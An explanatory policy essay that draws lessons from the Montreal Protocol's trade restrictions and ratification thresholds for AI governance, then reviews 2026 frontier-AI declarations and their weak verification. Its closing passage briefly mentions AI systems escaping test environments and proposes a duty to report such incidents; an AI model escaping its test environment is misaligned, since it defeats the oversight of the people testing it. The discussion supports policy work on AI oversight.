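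The Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Its members stopped buying the chemicals from most non-members, later stopped selling to them, and banned imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Factories therefore had little to gain by moving to a non-member country to supply members' markets. Non-members that could show they met the treaty's limits were exempt.

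The economist Scott Barrett gives these trade measures much of the credit for the treaty's success. Financial aid also mattered, since China and India joined only after the members agreed in 1990 to help poorer countries pay the costs of complying. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

AI is much harder to stop at a border than the chemicals banned under the Montreal Protocol. An inspector can test a refrigerator for those chemicals, but software written with an unregulated model looks like any other software. The treaty's members faced a similar problem with goods made using the chemicals but not containing them, such as some electronics, and decided in 1993 that banning imports of these goods was not feasible. Cheating on the treaty is also easier to detect, because air measurements can reveal emissions of the chemicals but not AI training runs. In 2018 scientists reported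 that emissions of one banned chemical were rising again, and they later used such measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China.

The best AI equivalent of the controlled chemicals is probably the advanced chip, a physical object that few companies can make. The United States already restricts chip exports to China, largely to protect its lead. A measure modelled on the Montreal Protocol would instead allow chip sales to any country that accepted the safety rules and let inspectors check how it used the chips.

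The treaty also took effect only once at least 11 countries with two thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it. Such a condition removes the fear of acting alone. Suppose there are two countries, and a safety rule costs the one that adopts it 3 but benefits both by 2. A country that adopts the rule alone loses 1, but if both adopt it, each receives a total benefit of 4 and gains 1 overall. Each can therefore safely promise to adopt the rule if the other does.

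The promise does not remove the temptation to cheat, because a country would gain 2 by secretly dropping its rule while the other kept to the agreement. The condition can also be too demanding. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty can't take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and it is still not in force. Rather than wait for everyone, a legislature could impose modest duties at once and add a limit on speed when its main rivals accept one that inspectors can check.

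### The promises of 2026

None of the year's main declarations on frontier AI includes such a limit:

| Document | Who is behind it | Is anyone bound? | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier," July | 1,171 employees of AI companies | No | Nothing, since it is a request |
| White House Accord, September | Six American AI and chip companies | By a voluntary promise | Safety controls, through audits |
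| Paris Call, November | Governments and companies, without the US or China | By a political promise | Published test results and some outside evaluations |
| Manchester Compact, planned for 2027 | Britain, through the G20 | Not yet | Nothing yet |

The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Its signatories, who include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, write that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. But the request concerns a way to confirm that rivals have slowed down too, which the other documents mostly lack.

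Companies sometimes pause training alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the July break-in led OpenAI to pause its own model training. But that was a response to an emergency, and a company under competitive pressure is unlikely to accept a long pause by itself.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Gan points out that it sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Audits may make each lab more careful. But in Gan's model, the labs keep racing even when each must devote a quarter of its computing to safety, so the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to about 54%.

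The Paris Call, a declaration that French President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November, covers more countries but leaves out important rivals. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies and invites others to join. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the US Treasury secretary took part in the talks, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

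Developers that signed the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) promise to build ways of shutting down their models, including during training, and to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk." Outsiders can see whether a company publishes its test results, but they can't check whether its shutdown mechanism works unless the company gives them access. The signatories agree only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incident reports would help. The Élysée's version lists verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version leaves it out.

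Britain's planned Manchester Compact could include the United States and China, because both belong to the G20. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks, and public confidence that AI is a force for good. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. But the G20 works by consensus and can't pass binding law, so the countries most reluctant to accept inspections could weaken the compact.

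Britain is putting this agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting makes sense for a limit on the speed of AI development, which could make British developers fall behind foreign rivals. There is less reason to delay a duty to report when AI systems escape test environments, because complying is cheap enough that few developers would leave the country to avoid it.
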